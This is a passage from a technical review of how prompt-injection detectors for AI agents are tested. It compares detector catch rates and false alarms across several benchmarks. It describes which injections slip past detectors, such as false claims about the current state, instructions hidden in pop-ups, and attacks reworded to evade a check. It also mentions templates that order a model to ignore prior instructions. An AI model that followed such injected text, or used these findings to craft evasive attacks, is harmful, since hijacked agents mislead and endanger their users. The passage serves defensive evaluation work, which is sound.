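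Their results for DRIFT show why the run on agents matters. DRIFT includes an isolator, a prompted language model that removes suspected injections from tool output before the agent reads it. With GLM-5 as the agent, 79 texts from four of the six kinds of attack they tested got past the isolator unaltered. A detection score would count all 79 as misses, but GLM-5 acted on only three of them (3.8%), compared with 14.1% of attacks of those kinds when it had no defence. For the other two kinds, false claims about the current state of things or about what a displayed value means, the texts that got through were about as effective as without the defence. The most useful figure is therefore the share of attacks that the detector misses and the agent acts on.

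Harmless texts should be of the same type as the attacks. If the attacks are image captions and the harmless texts are emails, a detector can do well just by recognising captions. The harmless texts should also include the kind of statement that the attack uses in place of an instruction. If an attack states a false price, for example, the harmless set needs true prices stated in the same way. Without them, a useless detector that flags every price would pass the test.

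### Counting attacks and comparing verdicts

A large set of attack texts may contain few different attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) addresses this problem in training agents to resist injection. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. Retraining the model on PISmith's larger collection protected it less well. The worst new attack hijacked 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the model retrained on RL-Hammer's collection. With only 40 tasks, that difference could be luck, although the pattern recurred in three of the four set-ups.

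The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools that find one trick and repeat it in new words. The tools check for variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. PIPETTE instead sorts successful attacks by technique. A tester can do the same before counting attacks, and should also group texts that come from the same template.

The comparison itself should go pair by pair. In this invented example, a tester has 100 pairs:

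| | Text without instruction flagged | Text without instruction missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Text with instruction flagged** | 45 | 35 |
| **Text with instruction missed** | 5 | 15 |

The detector flags 80 texts with instructions and 50 without, a difference of 30 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on the pairs where the two verdicts differ. Let b be the number of pairs where it flagged only the text with the instruction (35), c the number where it flagged only the other (5), and n the number of pairs. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

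√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here that comes to 0.056, so the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 41 points. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester has written several versions of each attack, the pairs are not independent and the formula's interval will be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues wrote up to three versions of each attack and calculated their intervals by resampling whole cases, so that all the texts from a case enter or leave the sample together.

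### What the detectors caught in WAInjectBench

WAInjectBench's malicious texts come from five published attacks. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) of three detectors and of an ensemble that flags a text if any of its detectors does.

| Attack and type of text | Explicit instruction? | Texts | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
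| VWA-Adv, image captions | yes | 94 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 40.4% |
| VWA-Adv, image captions | no | 204 | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| EIA, web page text | yes | 62 | 91.9% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| EIA, web page text | no | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-up, web page text | yes | 216 | 0.9% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| WASP, comments and issues | yes | 84 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% | 60.7% |
| VPI, emails and messages | yes | 31 | 54.8% | 38.7% | 0% | 71.0% |
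| VPI, web page text | yes | 114 | 95.6% | 86.0% | 0% | 98.2% |

Across all the attacks, PromptArmor's TPR is 45.6% when the injection contains explicit instructions and zero when it doesn't. The corresponding TPRs are 30.0% and zero for DataSentinel, 12.5% and 4.4% for Prompt Guard, and 47.9% and 4.4% for the ensemble. PromptArmor ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a current model with the same prompt might do better.

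Two more detectors caught no attacks in either group, so they can't be used to compare the groups. Known-answer detection flagged only three texts, all harmless. Embedding-T, a classifier that works on a language model's numerical representation of a text, flagged nothing. A different threshold would not have helped much, because its AUROC was 0.52 and chance is 0.5.

The 2,707 harmless texts match the attacks by type: 806 comments and issue reports, 226 image captions, 173 emails and messages, and 1,502 pieces of web page text. The match is imperfect because the harmless emails and messages come from two public spam collections and include old mail from Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001, so a detector could separate them from the attacks by period and topic. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on harmless captions from two captioning models, and no detector raised a false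 alarm on either set.

Single detectors rarely raised false alarms. PromptArmor flagged 0.25% of the harmless comments and DataSentinel flagged 1.99%. The ensemble flagged 2.48%, because its members tend to make mistakes on different texts. On comments, the ensemble was worse than PromptArmor alone, since it caught the same number of attacks but raised 20 false alarms instead of 2.

A web agent reads whole pages, and one flagged comment can stop it. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 2.48% per comment becomes about 15.5% for a page with six or seven comments, and would be close to 40% for a page with 20. The actual page-level rate could be lower, because comments on one page resemble each other and a detector's mistakes may cluster on a few pages.

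### Where the texts without instructions come from

All 390 texts without explicit instructions come from only two of the attacks, EIA and VWA-Adv, and neither provides pairs with the same goal.

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested attacks in which the attacker controls a web page and adds something to it, such as a copy of a form field, so that the agent types the user's data into the wrong place. To obtain one item of personal data, such as an email address, they used a short text that gives no order. To obtain the user's whole request, they used a text that gives one. At best, the first attack succeeded in 70% of the steps they tried and the second in 16%. Every detector missed the first attack, which worked better on agents, but the two attacks differed in their goal as well as in whether they contained an instruction, so the data can't separate the effects of those two differences.

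The attack also depends partly on the copied field, since the same label on the real field would be true and harmless. A text detector isn't given information about where a field sends its contents.

The number 186 is probably also misleading, because Liao and colleagues used a single sentence for this goal, with a blank for the type of data, and the example in WAInjectBench fits it. If the 186 texts were independent attacks, catching none of them would put a detector's true catch rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. With only ten distinct attacks, the limit would be 26%. If the texts are one sentence with different words in the blank, the result shows little more than that the detectors miss that sentence. Prompt Guard's perfect score on the 62 EIA texts with instructions has the same limitation, because those texts also follow a template. Prompt Guard caught none of the comments, emails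 or web page texts from WASP and VPI.

The VWA-Adv attacks in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) alter a product photo in ways people can't see, so that captioning software describes it in the attacker's words. Some attacks misstate a fact about the product, such as its price or colour. Others redirect the agent, for instance to put the product in the shopping cart. Redirecting the agent usually takes an instruction, while giving a false price doesn't, so here too the attacker's goal changes along with the form of the injection. In one set-up, the attack succeeded on 31% of the tasks for an agent running on GPT-4o, but that figure combines both goals, so the success rate of the false facts alone is unknown.

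Liu and colleagues used the captions of 298 altered photos as malicious texts, but some of those captions may not be attacks. When the attacker had access to the captioning model's internals, 92% of captions took up the attacker's text. Without that access, only 38% did. Unless they removed the failures, the group without instructions includes some ordinary captions, which a detector would be right to pass.

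Prompt Guard shows no clear gap between captions with explicit instructions and those without. It caught 12 of 94 with instructions and 17 of 204 without, a difference of 4.4 percentage points with a margin of error of nearly 8. PromptArmor caught 38 of 94 with instructions and none of the 204 without, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The pop-up attack is the strongest evidence against the idea that detectors miss attacks because they lack explicit instructions. All 216 of its texts contain explicit instructions, but the ensemble caught only three. Leaving out the pop-ups raises PromptArmor's TPR on texts with instructions from 45.6% to 70.6%. Liu and colleagues think the other text in the pop-up hides the instruction. The instruction may also look normal because web pages are full of buttons and banners that tell users to click. When given screenshots instead of text, GPT-4o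 flagged 75% of the pages with pop-ups, so the pages do contain evidence of the attack, but much of it is visual.

*Confidently Wrong* reports a similar case outside web pages. When genuine instructions with harmless wording were placed inside a document, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave them an average score of 0.005, the smaller version 0.003, and ProtectAI v2 0.070. To test whether the surrounding text caused the low scores, the experiment added up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. The added text lowered ProtectAI's score, while Prompt Guard 2's stayed near zero throughout. Prompt Guard 2's score depended more on whether the requested action was harmful, but the larger version still gave harmful requests inside a document a score of only 0.072.

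Detectors can therefore miss an attack even when it contains an explicit instruction. Scanners also miss many attacks hidden in skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular jobs. The best scanner tested in *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) caught 55.6% of the attacks whose harmful content was in the package from the start.

### The rewriting test

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to the paired design. They rewrote the 84 WASP comments and gave both versions to PromptArmor. Its TPR fell from 0.7024 to 0.3571, or from 59 texts to 30. Wilson's method, which suits proportions from small samples, gives these 95% intervals:

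| Comments | Flagged (of 84) | TPR | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, in the rewriting test | 59 | 70.2% | 59.8% to 79.0% |
| Rewritten | 30 | 35.7% | 26.3% to 46.4% |
| Original, in the main results | 51 | 60.7% | 50.0% to 70.5% |

The fall is 34.5 points. Its interval depends on how many pairs changed in each direction, and those counts are missing, but the totals limit them. The interval is narrowest, from 24 to 45 points, if PromptArmor lost 29 texts and gained none, and widest, from 15 to 54 points, if it lost 54 and gained 25. Either way, the fall is too large to put down to chance.

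The baseline in the last row of the table differs from the main results, which give 0.6071 for the same detector and attack on the original texts, or eight fewer detections. A different run, prompt or version of GPT-4o could explain the difference. With the lower baseline of 51 detections, the drop after rewriting shrinks to 25 points, and in the least favourable case its interval runs from about 5 to 45. So rewriting very probably reduced detection, but the size of the reduction is hard to estimate. A tester can avoid this problem by running the detector on the original texts twice and counting how many verdicts change.

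Liu and colleagues also did not check whether the rewritten comments still worked on an agent, so it's unclear whether the 54 that PromptArmor passed could have done any harm. If most would still have misled an agent, the test exposed a serious weakness, but if rewriting stopped most of them from working, PromptArmor was partly right to let them through. The original comments need the same check, because some attacks never work on a given agent. If the 84 comments came from a handful of templates, all the intervals above are also too narrow.

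Rewording an injection can lower detection even if the instruction survives, as the earlier tests on trigger words suggest. To attribute a drop in detection to the missing instruction, a tester needs a third version of each text that keeps the instruction but rewords it. Two people would then label every version afresh to establish which ones still contain an instruction.

### The same goal without an order

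Zhang and colleagues provide the better evidence, although they sorted their texts by the belief each one tries to change, not by whether it contains explicit instructions. A text can push a goal on the agent or give it a false decision rule, consequence, limit on the available actions, reading of some value, or description of the current situation. People who labelled a sample of 225 texts agreed with the intended category for 217.

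Goals and rules usually read as requests, while consequences and states usually read as claims. These categories only loosely track whether a text contains an explicit instruction, because an imperative can tell the agent how to interpret a value, and a text can state a goal without an imperative. Still, the categories range from texts that mostly give orders to texts that mostly don't.

The table compares three measurements. The first comes from a language model that was prompted to look for instructions and other manipulative insertions, and was given only the item containing the planted text, such as an email or review. The other two are average attack success rates across five agent models, one with no defence and one with DRIFT's isolator.

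| What the text tries to change | Flagged by the text-only check | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded behind the isolator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 98.9% | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 99.3% | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected consequences | 95.9% | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | 89.3% | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a value | 80.9% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
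| The current state | 66.3% | 18.6% | 12.1% |

With the goal and the harm held fixed, the text-only check missed about one in three injections that misstated the current state and about one in a hundred that pushed a goal. With the isolator in place, injections that misstated the current state succeeded 9.7 percentage points more often than those that pushed a goal (interval 5.9 to 14.0). Injections about the meaning of a value succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than those that pushed a goal (interval 3.4 to 11.2).

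The check flagged 95.9% of the texts in the consequences row, even though such a text typically makes a claim, for example that a smaller refund will cause trouble. Phrasing an attack as a statement is evidently not enough to hide it. Perhaps these detectors respond to visible pressure on the agent's decision, which a warning has and a plain false figure lacks. The data can't confirm this because nobody labelled the texts for explicit instructions. A tester should still include both warnings and plain false facts, and report the results separately.

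Zhang and colleagues also had the texts rewritten to get past the text-only check, which then flagged only 31.9% of the false statements of the current state and 74.3% of the texts that pushed a goal. In the four agent models they used for this comparison, attack success behind the isolator fell from 12.2% to 9.8% for false states and rose only from 1.7% to 2.4% for goals. It may have changed so little partly because the isolator is a different detector from the one the rewriting targeted. A TPR that halves after rewriting therefore doesn't mean that twice as many attacks succeed.

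The figures without a defence also show how much the pairing matters. Some cases had no usable text for some of the six categories, so each average in the table covers a slightly different set of cases. False states succeeded 3.6 percentage points more often than goals in the full set, but 12.4 points more often (21.8% against 9.4%) in the 37 cases that had usable texts for all six categories.

The agents ran on older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and current models may resist more of these attacks. The isolator also raised false alarms, removing legitimate content in 3.8% of runs with one of the two agents examined in detail and 4.8% with the other.

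A test that leaves out such texts can underestimate how often attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often at least one of three attacks per case would succeed behind the isolator. With three texts that push a goal, this would happen in 5.5% of cases. With three from the other categories, it would happen in 16.7%, a difference of 11.2 points (interval 7.1 to 15.3).

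## Checking whether a benchmark score holds for the text an agent reads

Most published detector scores come from a random split. Developers pool several datasets, train on most of the texts and test on the rest. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test data, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from.

The giveaway can be anything that the texts in one dataset share, such as the period or topic of the old Enron mail in WAInjectBench. A detector that relies on it may miss an injection in a present-day inbox.

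Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much detectors' scores could be inflated by recognizing which dataset a text came from. The benchmark pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and covers jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests as well as injections. For testing, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so for those eleven the source alone determines the label. By a rough calculation from the published counts, a detector that could tell only which dataset a text came from, and scored the text by that dataset's share of attacks, would have an AUROC of about 0.97.

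The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A simple classifier identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time using a language model's activations, and 96.6% of the time using a different representation of the same model's internals.

### Leaving one dataset out

A leave-one-dataset-out test takes this help away. For a collection of datasets D = {D₁, …, D_K}, the tester computes

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i),

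where D_i is the dataset left out, f_{D∖D_i} is a detector trained on all the others, and Metric is any score, such as accuracy. The tester repeats this until each dataset has been the one left out. The method is standard in research on how models cope with new kinds of data, and Fomin applied it to malicious prompts.

The detectors in this study are probes on the activations of four language models. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled texts into five equal parts. For each part, it trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that part.

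| Language model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

An AUROC of 0.912 translates into only modest detection at a low false-alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 3.0% of harmless texts, the Llama probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections. At 0.4%, it caught 20.5%, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. The paper's own figures therefore contradict Fomin's summary that the probes lead Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at matched false-alarm rates.

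The loss varies widely between datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other texts from Mosscap and 79.4% when it had not. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav collection of jailbreaks and injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard. The language model also matters. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none.

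Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling scores across runs. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUROC of its own, so the headline figure pools the scores from all runs, even though each run used a different probe. If one probe generally scores higher than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own texts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 for BIPIA to 0.73 for jayavibhav. This variation would still be a problem for an operator, who has to fix a threshold before the new text arrives. Detection was also poor on some datasets without pooling, with an AUROC of 0.655 within BIPIA compared with 0.994 within SafeGuard.

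### Shortcuts and attempts to remove them

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A probe gives every feature a weight. The test compares the weight w_j of feature j in the full probe with its weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i is left out:

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

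A feature with a weight of 4 in the full probe and 0.4 when one dataset is left out has a retention r_j of at most 0.1, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted every feature with a retention of 0.5 or less as a shortcut and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). These percentages depend on the cut-off, and for Llama the figure is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

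Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired much more often on attacks than on harmless texts, so a tester who only compares how often a feature occurs in each class, as with a list of trigger words, would mistake them for real signs of an attack. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC by 0.1 points, presumably because other features carry the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Training the probe against a second classifier trained to identify the dataset raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.4 points. Reweighting the datasets or attack types lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes made no difference. Switching off the shortcut features in Gemma gained 0.7 points.

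The remaining remedy was to remove the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Detection improved by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin takes this as evidence that the signals for which dataset a text comes from and whether it is an attack partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

The gap measures more than dataset recognition. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some kind of attack, and a detector may then fail because it has never seen anything similar. Both failures matter to anyone deploying a detector on new text, but they need different fixes. Training on more varied attacks would help with unfamiliar ones, while reducing dataset recognition requires harmless and malicious texts from the same sources.

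*PIDS-Bench* reports evidence of the same problem among harmless texts. Its DeBERTa encoder flagged 37.0% of the security-related prompts from LMSYS, which was not used in its training data. It flagged only 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly, and its training data included rewritten prompts from both. The prompts from the three sources also differ in how much they resemble instructions. This resemblance had a larger effect than the source, but the source still mattered after controlling for it.

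*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that read the record of an agent's finished session, including its tool calls, instead of screening each text beforehand. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. When it was trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, it scored 0.520, hardly better than guessing. AgentDojo is not too hard for the classifier, since it scored 0.996 there after training on other AgentDojo tasks.

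The detector's strongest sign of a harmless session in AgentDrift was the number 2026, which appeared in 74.2% of harmless training sessions and 4.6% of attacked ones. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks and definition of a successful attack, so Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference caused the failure.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Someone choosing among released detectors usually can't retrain them with a dataset left out. The alternative is to test them on text like the text they will screen. For an agent, that means tool output, which is mostly records, lists and short confirmations. Such output is hard to label by hand, and a language model's labels would bring in its own mistakes. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, from October 2026, gets labels without either:

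1. AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each of 97 tasks. The study runs these calls with no attack present and no language model involved. This gives 339 outputs that are harmless because nobody has planted anything in them.
2. It then places an attack wherever AgentDojo lets an outsider write, such as a calendar entry, and runs the same calls again.
3. Each new output is compared with its clean counterpart. An output that differs counts as injected, and one that is identical counts as harmless.

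Searching the outputs for the attack text failed because AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, a plain-text notation for records, and breaks long lines in new places. A search for exact copies labelled every output with one of the attacks as harmless, so each correct alarm would have counted as a false one. A tester who copies the method on a live system also needs to freeze timestamps and random identifiers, which change from run to run and would otherwise make every output look injected.

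The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It has different authors and tools from the first, and it returns JSON, another notation for records. The researchers replayed 675 tasks and collected 1,533 harmless outputs. Because τ-bench contains no attacks, they added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This produced 584 injected outputs. The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. It supplied 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts.

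The study ran fifteen detectors according to their developers' documentation. It left out Deepset and FMOPS, which flagged every passage of harmless software documentation. The table shows the share of injections each detector caught when its threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on the same benchmark.

| Detector | Year | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
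| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 2025 | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2025 | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant | 2024 | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 2023 | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
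| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 2024 | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is by far the best of fifteen detectors on BIPIA but ranks thirteenth on AgentDojo. Of the 105 possible pairs of detectors, 53 rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 in the opposite order, so choosing the detector with the higher BIPIA score would have picked the better one on AgentDojo about as often as chance. Kendall's τ, the difference between those two counts divided by the number of pairs, is 0.01.

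The two agent benchmarks rank 67 pairs of detectors in the same order and 38 in the opposite order, which gives a τ of 0.28. With only fifteen detectors, that could be chance or a moderate real link. Horizon-Labs leads on both benchmarks, and Wolf Defender does well on both. Prismor falls from 72.2% on one to 15.2% on the other, while Sheltron rises.

All these rates are for fixed, published attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector will lower them.

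The scores in the AgentDojo column are less certain than they look, because each depends on how the detector rates one or two unusual harmless outputs. The study ran three attack templates and counted 585 harmless outputs. But an output counts as harmless only if it is identical to the clean version, so these are 195 outputs counted three times. A 1% limit on false alarms allows five among the 585, and flagging one distinct output produces three, so a detector can flag only one.

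In a variant of the test where PIGuard saw only the values in each record and not the field names, it caught 3.0% of injections at 1% FPR. At its default threshold, it caught 74.3% and flagged 13 of the 195 harmless outputs (6.7%). A few harmless outputs with very high scores cause this gap. PIGuard still can't combine good detection with very few false alarms on AgentDojo, but a rate of 2.1% wrongly suggests that it can't detect these attacks at all.

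Other comparisons find that results depend on the test. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *PIArena* that defences generalise poorly across tasks. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), LLM Guard's injection scanner caught no injections at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate when the harmless prompts contained language typical of attacks.

### What the detectors had seen in training

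In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared open detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found PIGuard effective on BIPIA's emails and tables. Mozilla.ai described the tasks as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the detectors' training data, but this was wrong for PIGuard. *Passing the Test You Trained On* searched PIGuard's published training data for exact copies and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including the surrounding email, table or code.

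BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. The 95.1% in the table comes from the test half alone, and adding the training half raises it only to 97.9%, so PIGuard did not simply memorise attacks. But BIPIA takes both halves from the same source and inserts them into the same kinds of text. PIGuard's training data also contains 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, which stay in the benchmark even when only the test half of the attacks is used. The BIPIA score therefore shows how well PIGuard does on text like its training data, which is useful only if the agent will read similar text.

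PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts that each paired an attack with a generic request. In τ-bench, the attacks appear inside product names in JSON records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack gave PIGuard no measurable advantage when the attack appeared in a different kind of input.

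With only nine attacks, the test could have missed a small advantage. If the 584 outputs were spread evenly over the attacks, about 85 contained an unseen attack, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the unseen attacks to 8 points in favour of the seen ones. The interval would be wider if outputs with the same attack tend to get the same verdict.

The earlier tests on trigger words showed that detectors depend on wording. This comparison shows that the form of the training inputs also matters. PIGuard apparently handles an attack it learned as a short prompt differently when the same attack appears in a field of a record. Li and Liu noticed that formats such as CSV tables were rare in their sources and generated 435 extra examples in such formats, but these are a small part of the nearly 77,000 training texts.

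Horizon-Labs's results support the same explanation. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training data, which includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool output. A search of those five found no attack from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo template, although it would have missed reworded copies. Horizon-Labs, which trained on the same form of input as both agent benchmarks, still leads on both.

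Form doesn't explain every result, though. Sheltron's developers say it was also trained on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although its documentation mentions no such training. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published data to check the explanation, so it remains a guess for the other thirteen.

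### AgentDojo's attacks use overt commands

A high score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a detector catches injections without trigger words. AgentDojo's attack templates are explicit instructions to the model, and some are labeled as important or include an order to ignore what came before. Prismor was trained on direct injections typed as prompts, which these templates resemble, and that probably explains its results.

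There are also only a few templates. Abbasi and colleagues found that at least one of five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the AgentDojo sessions where an attack succeeded and in none of the sessions without an attack. A rule that only searched for those strings would have an AUROC of 0.998, but it would miss every attack that contained none of them.

The InjecAgent attacks used in τ-bench are also instructions, so even Horizon-Labs's 100.0% score there doesn't show that it would catch a false statement about where to send a backup. None of the three benchmarks separately tests injections that contain no explicit instruction.

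BIPIA comes somewhat closer with a group of attacks that still contain a request, but for an unrelated and harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. Prompt Guard 1 came next with 39%, and every other detector caught at most 20%. Sheltron was among those other detectors, yet it caught 87% of another group of attacks, which change how the model answers the user's own question. A single BIPIA score would hide this difference.

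### False alarms and blocked tasks

False alarms add up over the outputs in a task, as they do over the comments on a web page. *Passing the Test You Trained On* counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. These are the results for eight of the detectors at their default thresholds:

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
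| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

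ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs, which blocked 69.1% of the tasks. There were 339 outputs for 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task, so false alarms at that rate would block about 71% of tasks if they were independent. PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs but blocked fewer tasks, because more of its false alarms fell on the same tasks.

The count of blocked tasks may be too high, because a false alarm doesn't always stop a task. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill, and PIGuard gives its highest score, 1.00, to a record that only confirms the password change. If the system drops that record, the password has still been changed, and the agent might go on to pay the bill. If the system stops and asks a person, the person can let the record through. The count could also be too low, because a real agent may make more calls than the correct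 sequence requires, and each extra output is another chance of a false alarm.

False-alarm rates are much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks than detection rates are. Kendall's τ for the ranking of detectors by false alarms is 0.67, despite exceptions such as Prismor. Results on ordinary text are a poor guide to these rates, however. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. A tester can measure false alarms by running the detector on harmless outputs from the agent it is meant to protect, without writing any attacks.

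### How the format changes the verdict

The text in both agent benchmarks is mundane, so its format probably contributes to the high false-alarm rates. To check this, the study removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left the values. PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of injections it caught changed little, from 73.1% to 74.3%. Stripping the markup, links and badges from software documentation reduced the share of passages PIGuard flagged from 24.6% to 5.6%, and the share ProtectAI v2 flagged from 9.8% to 4.2%.

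Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. On τ-bench, it flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs when the label was "other" and 4.4% when the label correctly identified them as tool results. A team that leaves such a setting at its default could reject a good detector, or deploy it and block most harmless outputs.

*PIDS-Bench* took harmless prompts on security topics and wrapped them in JSON, padded them with other text, or added a prefix resembling a system prompt. ProtectAI v2 flagged 45.3% of the altered prompts, compared with 21.6% of the full set they came from. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33.2%, compared with 15.2%. These figures combine all three changes, so they don't show how much the JSON alone contributed. The prefix may also have made some prompts reasonable to flag.

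Cleaning up the format is easy and worth trying, but it doesn't make a poor detector good. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Giving Sheltron the correct source label lowered its detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at the same false positive rate.

### When injections are rare

Take an agent that reads 100,000 tool outputs, 10 of them injected, and give its detector the best AgentDojo result, a TPR of 82.2% at 1% FPR:

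| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 injected outputs | about 8 | about 2 |
| 99,990 harmless outputs | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Someone who reviews the alarms will find one injection for every 122 false alarms or so. The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of outputs that are injected, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

With π = 0.0001, this gives a precision of 0.8%. The same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 98.8% on a test set with equal numbers of injected and harmless outputs. At 3.5 outputs per task, the 1,000 false alarms would interrupt close to 1,000 of the agent's roughly 28,600 tasks.

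Published results show the same collapse in precision. The DeBERTa encoder in *PIDS-Bench* has a precision of 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an injection and 0.070 when one in a thousand is. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless text. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of one detector of hijacked sessions, assuming that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. It was 0.117 when the other sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when they were harmless but chosen to look suspicious.

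For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one harmless output in 12,000. No test described here is large enough to confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true rate of 0.9% would also raise none about one time in twenty. A tester would need about 37,000 independent harmless outputs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.008%.

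The study picked each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs it then used to measure detection, which favours the detectors. A team should also set the threshold on one batch of its agent's outputs and count false alarms on another.

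## What cannot be told from the text alone

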